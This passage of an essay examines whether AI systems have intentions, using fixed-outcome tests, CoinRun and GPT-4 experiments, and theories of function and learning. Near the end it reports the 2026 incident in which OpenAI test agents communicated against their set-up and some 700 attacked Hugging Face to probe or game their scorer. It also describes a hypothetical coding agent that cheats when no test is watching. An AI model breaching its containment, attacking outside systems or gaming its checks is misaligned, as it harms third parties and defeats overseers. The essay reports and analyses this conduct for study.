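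Friedman and Duede make a similar point about commitment. Williams takes the influence of rival rhymes as a sign that the model has not committed itself, but people who have settled on a plan also keep fallbacks in mind. Priya might intend to fly and still choose a hotel near the station in case the airline goes on strike. The alternative affects how she carries out her plan, but she still has one. Friedman and Duede conclude that a feature's role is hard to see in one isolated task. They want researchers to vary the model's training, standing instructions, prompts, tools and how much of the conversation it can use, and to see what the model does.

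They borrow an example from neuroscience. Biologists studying weakly electric fish had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the biologists realised that prey produces much more local signals. They then tested the fish with local signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good objection to inferring an intention from a single feature in a single couplet, but a weaker one to looking inside models at all. The most informative internal studies change a feature and then watch what the model does, so they are already partly studies of behaviour. Behaviour alone also leaves questions open, because an agent that keeps missing a goal may not be pursuing it, or may be pursuing it with the wrong map, and the two can look the same from outside. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods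 can produce important results, and they disagree with Williams largely about how much such methods can establish without wider testing.

Researchers could test their point about fallbacks by combining the two approaches. A traveller whose fallback is the train takes it only if the airline cancels her flight. If she sometimes takes the train when the flight is on time, and she has no new reason to change her mind, the train was never just a fallback. Researchers could track "rabbit" and "habit" through a single line, making "rabbit" unsuitable partway through in some runs but not others. If "habit" replaces "rabbit" only when "rabbit" has become unsuitable, Friedman and Duede's reading is the better one. If "habit" often replaces it anyway, Williams is right that the model had not settled on an ending.

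## The view that intention can be tested by fixing the outcome

Alice waters her plants in the evenings. If she knew they would grow just as well without her, she would stay indoors, so she is evidently watering them to make them grow. She also flattens the grass on her way to the flower bed, but she would still go out if she knew somebody else was going to flatten it anyway, so she isn't trying to flatten it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would serve the agent just as well, provided that other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

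This definition concerns the intention with which an agent acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from an intention for the future. It applies to Priya when she buys her ticket to Norway, but not to the decision she made in March. It doesn't require a state with the features Williams looked for inside language models.

The idea builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent assigns every possible outcome a number, called its *utility*. The agent then picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it.

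### Bob's garage

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Suppose the payout adds 10 to his utility, the fire subtracts 1, and he doesn't care about the car. The table gives his utility when different outcomes are certain whatever he does.

| Certain to happen anyway | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
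| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| The payout | 9 | 10 |
| The ruin of Alice's car | 9 | 0 |

If he is certain to get the payout whatever he does, leaving the garage alone yields 10, at least as good as the 9 he gets from the fire, so he intends the payout. If the car is certain to be ruined whatever he does, leaving the garage alone still yields nothing and he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to ruin the car.

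The general condition, with the notation slightly simplified, is

E[*U*(π)] ≤ E[*U*(π̂; *Y* = *Y*(π) in *W*)].

π is the policy the agent follows, and π̂ is an alternative from a *reference set* of policies it could have followed. *U* is the agent's total utility, and E is the expected value. *Y* is a set of variables, such as whether the insurer pays, and *Y*(π) is the values they would have under π. *W* is the set of circumstances in which those values are held fixed. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, and the right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if it still got the same outcomes for *Y*. In the payout example, the condition is 9 ≤ 10.

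The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* only if no smaller *Y* or *W* would satisfy the condition. Without this requirement, Bob would count as intending to ruin the car, because fixing the payout and the ruin together also gives 9 ≤ 10. Fixing the payout alone satisfies the condition, so the requirement excludes the ruin from what Bob intends.

*Y* can contain several outcomes because people can have several reasons for doing something. Suppose Bob hates Alice, and the ruin of her car is worth 3 to him, so burning the garage yields 12. If the payout is fixed, leaving the garage alone is worth 10, and if the ruin is fixed, it is worth 3, so Bob still burns the garage in either case. If both are fixed, leaving it alone is worth 13 and he stops, so he intends both. If the ruin were worth only 0.5 to him, burning would yield 9.5, and fixing the payout alone would be enough to stop him. He would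 be pleased about the car without having intended to destroy it. The dividing line is at 1, the cost of the fire. This is a sensible place for it because if the ruin were worth more than that, Bob would burn the garage just to spite Alice, even without insurance.

### What the newer definition corrects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. The first determines whether an agent intends to *affect* a variable, using a test much like the one above. If so, the agent intends to *bring about* whichever possible value of that variable has the highest expected utility. They need the second step for cases such as a doctor operating on a patient with lung cancer. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend the death.

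The second step fails when the best outcome depends on luck. Suppose Alice must decide whether to water her plants before she knows if it will rain, and the chance of rain is one half. If it rains, the plants flourish whatever she does, which is worth 6 to her. If it stays dry, they survive if she waters them, which is worth 4, and otherwise die, which is worth 0. Watering lowers the total by 1. Her expected value is 4 if she waters them (½ × 6 + ½ × 4 − 1) and 3 if she doesn't (½ × 6 + ½ × 0), so she waters them.

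The best outcome is that the plants flourish, so the older definition implies that she intends this, although only rain can bring it about. It also implies that she does not intend them to survive a drought, although that is her only reason for watering them. The newer definition gets both right, because *W* allows the outcome to be fixed in dry weather alone. If the plants were going to survive a drought anyway, not watering would be worth 5, more than the 4 for watering. Ward and colleagues make the same criticism of the older definition, using the example of a recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, in their sense, only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

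### Foreseen side effects

Bob did not intend Alice to lose her car, but he knew that she would, and his lack of intent is unlikely to comfort her. This is why lawyers recognise *oblique intent* towards virtually certain side effects, as well as *direct intent* towards what an agent aims at as an end or a means.

The fixed-outcome test captures direct intent, including intended means. Suppose lightning were certain to burn the garage tonight. Bob would then collect the insurance without striking a match and do at least as well as before, so he intends the garage to burn. Similarly, a robot that fetches coffee may intend to find the beans, work the machine and stop people from switching it off before the coffee is ready.

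For oblique intent, Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adds a separate definition. Suppose an agent performs action *a* intending result *y*. It obliquely intends a further effect *x* if

P(*x* | *a*) > *C* or P(*x* | *a*, *y*) > *C*,

where P is probability and *C* is a threshold close to 1. The effect must be nearly certain given the action, or nearly certain given that the action achieves its aim.

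The second condition is needed for people who use unreliable means. In one of his examples, a man puts a bomb on his own aeroplane to collect the insurance, but the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, so the first condition fails. But if the man gets his payout, they will certainly be dead, so he meets the second condition and obliquely intends their deaths. Neither condition involves utility, so oblique intent is easier to establish than direct intent when nobody knows what an agent values.

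A second paper by the same author, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), draws on the law to list twelve requirements for a definition that could apply to a machine. They include the following:

- The agent must foresee the outcome, by its own estimate of what its actions cause.
- The outcome need not be likely. An assassin who shoots from very far away intends to kill, even if he expects to miss.
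- The outcome need not happen.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it.
- An agent intends the results of a future action only if it is committed to that action.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent is much broader than the test with fixed outcomes. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it freely chooses an action, foresees that the action can cause the result, and aims at the result. The agent also counts as aiming at the result if some other action was less likely to cause it. Ashton points out that courts infer aims from conduct in a similar way. But this second clause covers too much. Leaving the garage alone was less likely to ruin Alice's car, so Bob would directly intend the ruin, and little would be left for oblique intent to cover. A careful driver would directly intend any accident she could foresee, since staying at home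 is safer. Ashton sees a related danger in using the clause to control machines, because a very cautious self-driving car might never leave the garage.

### Doing without the agent's beliefs

Applying the test to Bob requires knowing what he values and what he thinks will happen. Ashton thinks this is easier to determine for machines than for people, because an expert can inspect a machine's internal workings. But a learned system's beliefs about cause and effect are hard to identify this way, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour.

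They represent an agent as a *policy oracle*, Γ, which gives the policy the agent would follow in each version of its environment. If *M* is the actual environment and *M*′ is the same environment with the outcome fixed, the agent behaviourally intends the outcome when

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*′),

again with nothing smaller sufficing. An experimenter makes the outcome certain and watches whether the agent does something else. She needs no list of utilities.

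The two versions agree under two conditions, according to a theorem in the paper. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it does the best it can by its own utilities in every altered environment. It must also drop its original policy whenever an alternative is equally good.

The proof starts from the fact that fixing an outcome at the value it already has under the agent's policy does not change what that policy yields. If the agent did not intend the outcome, every alternative is still worse than the original policy once the outcome is fixed, so an optimal agent does not change its behaviour. If it did intend the outcome, some alternative is at least as good once the outcome is fixed. An optimal agent must switch if that alternative is better, and the rule about ties makes it switch if the two are equal.

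A tie occurs if Bob's loss of 1 comes from losing the garage rather than from the trouble of lighting it, because lightning would then leave him with 9 whether or not he struck a match. Without the rule, he might strike it anyway, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he had not intended the garage to burn.

### The coin and the end of the level

*CoinRun* is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Normally the coin is at the right end. Langosco and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on this version, then put the coin elsewhere. The agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many places, went to the coin wherever it was.

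Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to both agents. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the first agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one. The second agent no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it intended to get the coin. To apply the definition fully, they would have had to check every smaller set of outcomes, which they concede is infeasible.

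The verdict on the first agent is more secure than the one on the second. Putting a coin in an agent's path makes the coin easy to get, but does not guarantee that the agent will get it regardless of what it does. The second agent may have changed course because the coin had moved, as a person would after hearing that the bakery had moved to another street. A stricter experiment would credit the agent with a coin at the start, keep the level running and check whether it still looked for one.

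The first CoinRun agent is also a problem for a more generous account of what such systems intend. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention. Someone acts with the intention of causing X if she wants X, believes that her action might cause it, and acts because of that belief. The paper suggests that an agent rewarded for X could count as wanting it. Training makes actions that led to X more probable, and this might count as the belief, although the paper grants that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. But the first CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting the coin and still ran past it, so a reward for X is not enough to show that an agent wants X.

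Duff also proposed a *test of failure*, on which an agent intends a result if the action would have failed without it. Bob's plan fails if the insurer refuses to pay, but not if Alice's car survives. This test removes an outcome instead of guaranteeing it, and the two methods usually agree. They can differ when an agent has more than enough reason to act. Suppose Bob has two insurance policies that each pay 10. If an experimenter makes either payout impossible, Bob will still burn the garage for the other, so removing the payouts one at a time suggests that he intends neither. If the experimenter instead guarantees both payouts, Bob won't burn the garage, which correctly indicates that he intends the payouts.

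### Tests on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. In one dialogue, a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he also wrote that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 told him to chew a regular-strength aspirin if he was not allergic. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him seek medical help.

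In another test, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it described a long yellow fruit and asked him to guess what it was. If he mentioned a banana himself, GPT-4 agreed that it was a good choice, but if he mentioned an apple, it kept steering him towards bananas. In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana", so it treated getting him to say "monkey" as a means to getting him to say "banana".

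The apple matters because language models change their replies for many reasons. If the experimenters had tried only the banana, they could not have ruled out that GPT-4 would drop the game whichever fruit the user named. The dialogue about the heart attack has no such comparison. The experimenters also had to decide which differences in wording counted as a change of policy, and they included any difference in meaning. To draw firm conclusions, they would need to know how often an irrelevant extra sentence changes the reply as much.

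Applied mechanically, the test gives the wrong result in one dialogue. The user pasted French instructions for making the explosive C-4 and asked for an English translation, which GPT-4 provided. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The test therefore implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once he had the knowledge.

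Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach him about explosives. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the extra sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case, they think, it may have intended to instruct him. On either explanation, the added sentence not only fixed an outcome but also changed how GPT-4 understood the situation or what it was trying to do. An experimenter could check this by having the user name the explosive but say he does *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal, rather than the user's supposed knowledge.

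The case also shows that the theorem is far from covering real models. Ward and colleagues argue that the theorem roughly applies to GPT-4 because the model adapts to a wide range of prompts and tasks, which makes it roughly a robustly optimal agent. But the theorem covers only agents that are optimal in every altered environment. It sets no limit on how wrong the test can be about an agent that is even slightly less than optimal, and a model that translates a dangerous text until somebody points out the danger is far from optimal.

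Later work has used the definition in different ways. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses it to build benchmarks that test whether models consistently intend outcomes that are helpful, harmless or useful for reaching other goals, and concludes that they can. The benchmarks improve on single dialogues because consistency across many cases is harder to explain as an accident of wording. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) adopts a version of the definition to study self-consciousness in language models, but its formula compares the two policies without holding any outcome fixed. Applied to Bob, the formula would compare 9 with 0 and imply that he intended nothing. Cano Córdoba treats intention as a matter of degree, measures an agent's "agency" and "intention quotient" numerically, and examines counterfactual scenarios when the record of one incident provides too little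 evidence. Published applications to the most recent language models seem to be rare.

### Choosing the alternatives, the variables and the utilities

The test's result for an action can depend on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who can fund five schools and four clinics, two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8 after the cost.

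When the only alternative is doing nothing, the test implies that he intends to support both schools and clinics. Doing nothing would be worth only 5 if the five schools were guaranteed and only 4 if the four clinics were, so both must be guaranteed to match the 9 from his chosen programme. The result changes when the other programme is added to the reference set. If five schools were guaranteed, that programme would also provide five clinics and be worth 10, more than the 9 from his chosen programme. Guaranteeing the schools is now enough, so the test implies that he does not intend to support clinics, although he cares about them just as much.

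Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend comparing an action with a default, which is often doing nothing. This gives the right answer for the philanthropist, but a chatbot has no obvious default. The default could be printing nothing, refusing, or giving a vaguer reply, and each comparison might produce a different list of intentions. The behavioural test doesn't require choosing a default, because it observes what the system does instead when told that the outcome is certain, but the experimenter still has to choose how to tell it.

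Anyone applying the test also has to decide how finely to divide up events. In a variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the hit and the death are separate variables, the person who pulls the lever intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend him to die. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. This dependence is tolerable when everyone agrees on how the agent represents the situation, but people often disagree about how a language model represents it.

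The test can miss even an agent's main goal. Suppose a student values good grades at 10, the job they will get her at 10, and the effort of studying at −1. Studying is then worth 19. If the grades were certain, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so she wouldn't study. If only the job were certain, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. By this test, she intends the grades but not the job, though she values them equally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. The newer definition needs the same fix because it still requires that no smaller set of outcomes suffices.

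The utilities are also a problem, because the test depends on what an agent would gain in situations that could hardly occur, such as an insurer paying out for a garage that is still standing. Ashton asks whether an agent should get any utility from a payout without the disaster that is supposed to cause it. Suppose someone assigns the payout a value of 10 only when there has been a fire. Then guaranteeing the payout does not make leaving the garage alone any better, and the test's result is that Bob intends the fire but not the money. This mistake is easy to spot because everyone knows that people like money, but there is no comparable common knowledge about what a language model values.

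*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point by comparing models with animals. Observers can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so they can work out what it believes from what it does. They are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. For example, one of the two explanations of GPT-4's translation refers to what it believed, and the other to what it was aiming at.

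### Adjusting to an outcome and intending it

A thermostat passes the behavioural test. If the sun will keep the room at 20 degrees, the thermostat leaves the boiler off, so it behaviourally intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but say it is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. For Dennett, the test would be a careful way to find out which goals best explain a system's behaviour.

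On Bratman's view, the test leaves out what distinguishes an intention from other goals. In his example, a video-game player shoots at two targets, knowing he can hit only one. If the left-hand target were certain to fall whenever his shot would have hit it, he could stop shooting at it and do just as well. The definition therefore implies that if he hits it, he does so intentionally. Bratman agrees, but denies that the player ever intended to hit that target, because he had not settled on hitting it rather than the other.

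Ward and colleagues claim that their definition does capture commitment, because an agent commits its future decisions when it chooses a policy. But a policy could include cancelling a trip to Norway on seeing a photograph of Split. An agent with that policy might buy a ticket to Norway on Monday and pass the test for intending to go there, then cancel the trip on Tuesday only because it saw the photograph.

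## Whether training gives a system aims of its own

An engineer chose the temperature a thermostat responds to and connected its switch. In a neural network, a training procedure sets millions of weights according to the results they produce, much as natural selection preserves useful traits, and nobody chooses the weights one by one. The trained network may behave as if it had a purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of history gives a system reasons of its own or only the appearance of having them.

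### Functions without a designer

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, even though nobody designed the heart. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explained such functions by their history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and a silent heart would have done just as well. This history also sets a standard, so a heart that stops pumping is failing to do what natural selection favoured hearts for.

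Teleosemantics extends the idea to content. In an example from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a type of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce because it carried information about flies. The same activity in today's frogs therefore has the function of carrying that information, and it represents flies. On this view, Dennett's frog is mistaken when it snaps at a lead pellet. Fodor objected that selection cannot favour representing flies over representing small dark moving things if nearly all such things near the ancestral frogs were flies.

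Something can also persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites Christopher Boorse's example of a leaking gas hose that nobody mends because the gas poisons anyone who tries. Keeping repairers away is not the leak's function. A function is also different from an aim, since a heart has a function but doesn't want anything.

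### Dretske's argument about learning

Fred Dretske asked how a state's meaning could affect what the state causes. When a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word, the pitch and volume break it, and the word's meaning is irrelevant. Perhaps brain states likewise move the body regardless of what they mean.

His answer was that learning can make meaning relevant. Suppose a bird's visual system enters state R whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in R. Dretske required three things for the pecking to be an action:

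1. R is correlated with red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R is correlated with red pellets.

If R had been correlated with gravel instead, the bird would not have learned to peck when in R. The correlation therefore helps explain why R now causes pecking. Dretske concluded that R has come to represent red pellets and causes the pecking because of what it represents.

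A thermostat also has a state correlated with cold that turns on the heating. But that correlation explains the wiring only because an engineer knew about it. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have a state correlated with the season, and this correlation helps explain why the plant's ancestors did well. Neither the thermostat nor the plant acquired the connection by learning.

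Daniel Dennett asked why the connection between a state and the behaviour it causes has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Two chicks might share a state R that makes them peck at red pellets, one because it learned to and the other because it hatched that way. Dretske's account implies that only the first chick pecks because of what R means, which is hard to accept if reasons depend on what an animal is like now. Butlin partly defends the account by suggesting that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it. The first chick would have learned to peck at blue pellets if those had tasted better, whereas the second would have started with red ones regardless.

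### Adjusting one weight

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A toy example with one adjustable weight shows how its training bears on Dretske's conditions. Suppose a unit in a network has activity *h* = 1 when a picture contains round black eye patches, and *h* = 0 otherwise. For pictures that set off the unit, the network estimates the probability of a panda as

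*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*wh*)),

where *w* is the weight that connects the unit to the answer "panda". It starts at 0.

1. A picture of a panda sets off the unit, so *h* = 1 and *p* = 0.5.
2. The training procedure compares this estimate with the correct label, *y*, which is 1 for a panda and 0 for anything else.
3. It changes *w* by η(*y* − *p*)*h*, where η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.5, *w* rises to 0.25.
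4. The next panda gets a probability of about 0.56, and *w* rises again.
5. If a badger sets off the unit, *y* is 0 and *w* falls.

After thousands of pictures, *w* hovers around the value at which *p* matches the share of pandas among the pictures that set off the unit. That value is about 2.9 if the share is 95 per cent, and 0 if it is half, in which case the unit has almost no influence. When the unit does cause the answer "panda", it does so because it correlates with pandas, which meets Dretske's third condition. In a real network, training also changes what sets off each unit, so the detector and its connection develop together.

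The comparison with natural selection is looser. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, while gradient descent works on one network and calculates which small changes to its weights would reduce the error. Nicholas Shea, whose view Butlin adopts, treats learning from feedback as a separate source of functions. Such learning, like natural selection, preserves features because of their effects and can build complex ways of reliably producing a result. Some parts of a trained network may still have no function. For example, if no training picture activated a unit, the weight leading from it would keep its random starting value.

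It is also unclear which function training gives a language model's states. Pretraining rewards predicting words, so a state might have the function of tracking the word "panda" rather than pandas. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some models, particularly those tuned with human feedback, have a causal history that connects their states to the world. For example, people who know about pandas might rate true answers about them more highly. Facts about pandas, and not only patterns in text, would then help determine which states training preserves.

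Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier. AlexNet meets Dretske's three conditions for performing an action when it labels a panda.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Butlin thinks this shows that Dretske's conditions are too weak, because AlexNet classifies images without pursuing anything. Its training supplies the right answer for each image, and the answer AlexNet gives doesn't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next.

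Suppose a simulated courier can pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or fetch a pass worth nothing. With the pass, it can enter a building and earn 10 points. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from action *a* in situation *s*, and corrects it by

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Let all the estimates start at 0, let γ be 0.9, and let the system make each correction in full. The first time the courier enters the building, the estimate for entering rises to 10. The next time it fetches the pass, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for fetching the pass rises to 9. It will now fetch the pass rather than take the coin, because of what the pass leads to.

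Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*. In his view, a system is an agent if and only if it selects some of its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how outputs contribute to later success. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices do not change the situation it faces. A program that plans with a map its programmer supplied is not an agent either, because it has not learned anything. A courier whose weights stop changing after training remains an agent, because its behaviour still results from the right kind of learning.

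Engineers could record everything the courier does and train a second network to copy it, using the same method as AlexNet's. Butlin says that the copy would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically, because its own training was not sensitive to what fetching the pass leads to. This strange consequence of the condition about history matters in practice, since developers do train models on the outputs of other models. It is far from obvious that having an aim depends on the past in the way that a banknote's value depends on who issued it. On Bratman's account, whether a state is an intention depends on what it does in its holder's present planning.

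Butlin's conditions also exclude language models that have learned only to predict text. During pretraining, a model's guess does not affect the next passage it sees, so the model cannot learn to choose a word for its later effects. Reinforcement learning can teach it to do so on tasks with many steps, in which each command changes what the model reads next. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) thinks it reasonable to say that systems also act for reasons if they use a model of their surroundings to look ahead. The courier has only a stored number in favour of fetching the pass, whereas a system that looked ahead would predict that the pass would get it into the building.

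van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, ask for something more individual. What an agent does must reflect what that particular system has experienced and learned, as a cat's habit of pushing glasses off tables reflects its own past. They conclude that language models are not yet agents. Thousands of copies of a model may share the results of one training run, so it is unclear whether that run belongs to the past of any one copy.

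### Whether the trained system pursues reward

Even if reinforcement learning produces agents, they may not want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If engineers reward a robot for picking up litter, they reinforce its tendencies to recognise litter, approach it and put it away. The robot could come to seek litter without representing reward. Similarly, CoinRun's first agent ran past the coin that had earned it rewards in training.

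Some systems do calculate reward. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records the writer Gwern's objection to Turner that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. One algorithm that Butlin describes keeps a table of the reward it expects in each situation, looks several steps ahead and chooses the sequence with the highest total. Its choices therefore depend on a representation of reward. But if engineers froze the table, the system would keep following those estimates even if no more reward came.

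Another possibility is that reward gives a system evidence about what is valuable. De Font Reaulx illustrates the general idea with someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less. The new information changes what the person wants without any reward or punishment.

Turner's argument does not refute Butlin's account of goals, because Butlin is describing the standard by which a system's actions succeed or fail, not what it is to have a goal in mind. He holds that the system's history of learning sets this standard. A robot could therefore fail by the standard set by reward while successfully pursuing something else.

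The litter robot may have any of four things that people loosely call a goal:

| What it has | What this means for the robot | What would be evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition | It tends to approach crumpled paper | It does so repeatedly |
| A function | Training preserved a detector because it helped get litter into the bin | The training record shows how the detector affected success |
| A represented goal | A state stands for paper being in the bin and guides the robot's movements | Editing that state changes where the robot takes the paper |
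| A goal it would keep | It still gets paper into the bin when circumstances change | It finds another way when someone moves the bin or blocks its path |

A represented goal may not carry over to new circumstances. If all the bins in training were green, the robot might represent the goal as "paper at the green thing" and take the paper to a green door when someone paints the bins blue. Of the four, training guarantees only dispositions that score well in training, and only if it succeeds. The goal that the robot would keep when circumstances change is the closest to an intention, provided it also resists reconsideration and guides further planning.

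### Functions from makers and deployers

If a neural network is a tool, its functions may come from people's intentions rather than from training. A screwdriver, for example, is for turning screws because people make and use it for that. But nobody writes a network's inner workings by hand, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that its components have no functions derived from people's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do.

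*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes *deployment functions*. A system's function is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is whatever it does that helps the system do this, even if nobody knows about it. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on this account the minerals' function was to form them.

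The proposal suits much of what engineers want to know. Suppose a chatbot repeats a popular myth in answer to a factual question. People deploy the chatbot to answer questions truthfully, so by that standard the state responsible is malfunctioning. If only pretraining counted, the same state might be working perfectly, since it helps to predict what people write. The paper argues that people who study the insides of models mostly want to explain how well components serve their present use, and that training history is less relevant to this.

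Basing a state's content on its function in deployment works less well for behaviour that nobody intended. A coding agent might have a state that tracks whether an automated test is checking its work and makes it cheat when no test is running. The state contributes nothing to writing good programs, so it has no deployment function. If content depended only on such functions, the state would represent nothing, even though researchers could use it to predict the cheating and could edit it to stop the cheating. A defender could say that the state also helps with honest work and gets its content from that, but it might not help. Training history explains this case better. If cheating earned rewards, training could have preserved the state because it made cheating possible, whatever the developers wanted.

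Deployment functions also leave the content of a network's states derived, because that content comes from people's purposes. What the states are about could change when the network changed owners, as with Dennett's vending machine in Panama. The proposal may therefore be a good account of how a tool represents things without giving the tool any aims of its own.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

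In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of them impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* said the goal was to steal test solutions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that marked the agents' work.

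Among the evidence was the reasoning the agents had written out. The investigators had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent with one or more apparent reasons. They labelled 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When the AI systems chose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and warned that these two motives were often hard to separate.

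The agents' behaviour also supports the judgement. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, the agents had a general way of producing the expected answers within four hours. They could have stopped there if they had wanted only the answers. Instead they kept going, and wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so a false belief about the scorer would explain their persistence better than a wish for answers alone.

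This gives an interpretationist good reason to say that the agents really were motivated by a wish to understand the scorer, as long as that explanation keeps predicting what they do. Searle would call "motivated" a figure of speech, useful for describing the agents' commands and the readable text in their records. Bratman's account requires more than a motive. METR found that many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful, which sounds more like exploring than carrying out a plan. However, an agent that changed methods while continuing to work on the scorer could still be committed to an end.

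The fixed-outcome test would check whether the agents would have stayed out of Hugging Face if someone had already given them a full account of the scorer. METR could not run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

The agents' strong interest in the scorer could mean that they wanted reward. But some took risks with their own tasks to get information for others, which would be surprising if each cared only about its own score. This evidence is mixed, because several had already judged their own chances to be close to nil and may have had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases, so what looks like concern for other agents could be a disposition carried over from training.

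On Dretske's and Butlin's accounts, calling the agents "motivated" is also a claim about their past. It is true only if learning connected the relevant states to the agents' actions because of what those states indicated or what the actions led to. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings cannot settle whether the agents were motivated in this sense. The functions the agents were deployed to serve don't establish it either, because nobody deployed them to attack Hugging Face. At most, an account based on those functions implies that something in the agents malfunctioned.

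## Capturing attention and wanting something

Nobody deployed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but platforms do deploy recommenders to hold people's attention. A user still scrolling at one in the morning may say that the app wants her to stay. Something has evidently kept her there, but it is less clear that anything in the app has a state of its own that favours her staying and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

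### How a feed learns to hold people

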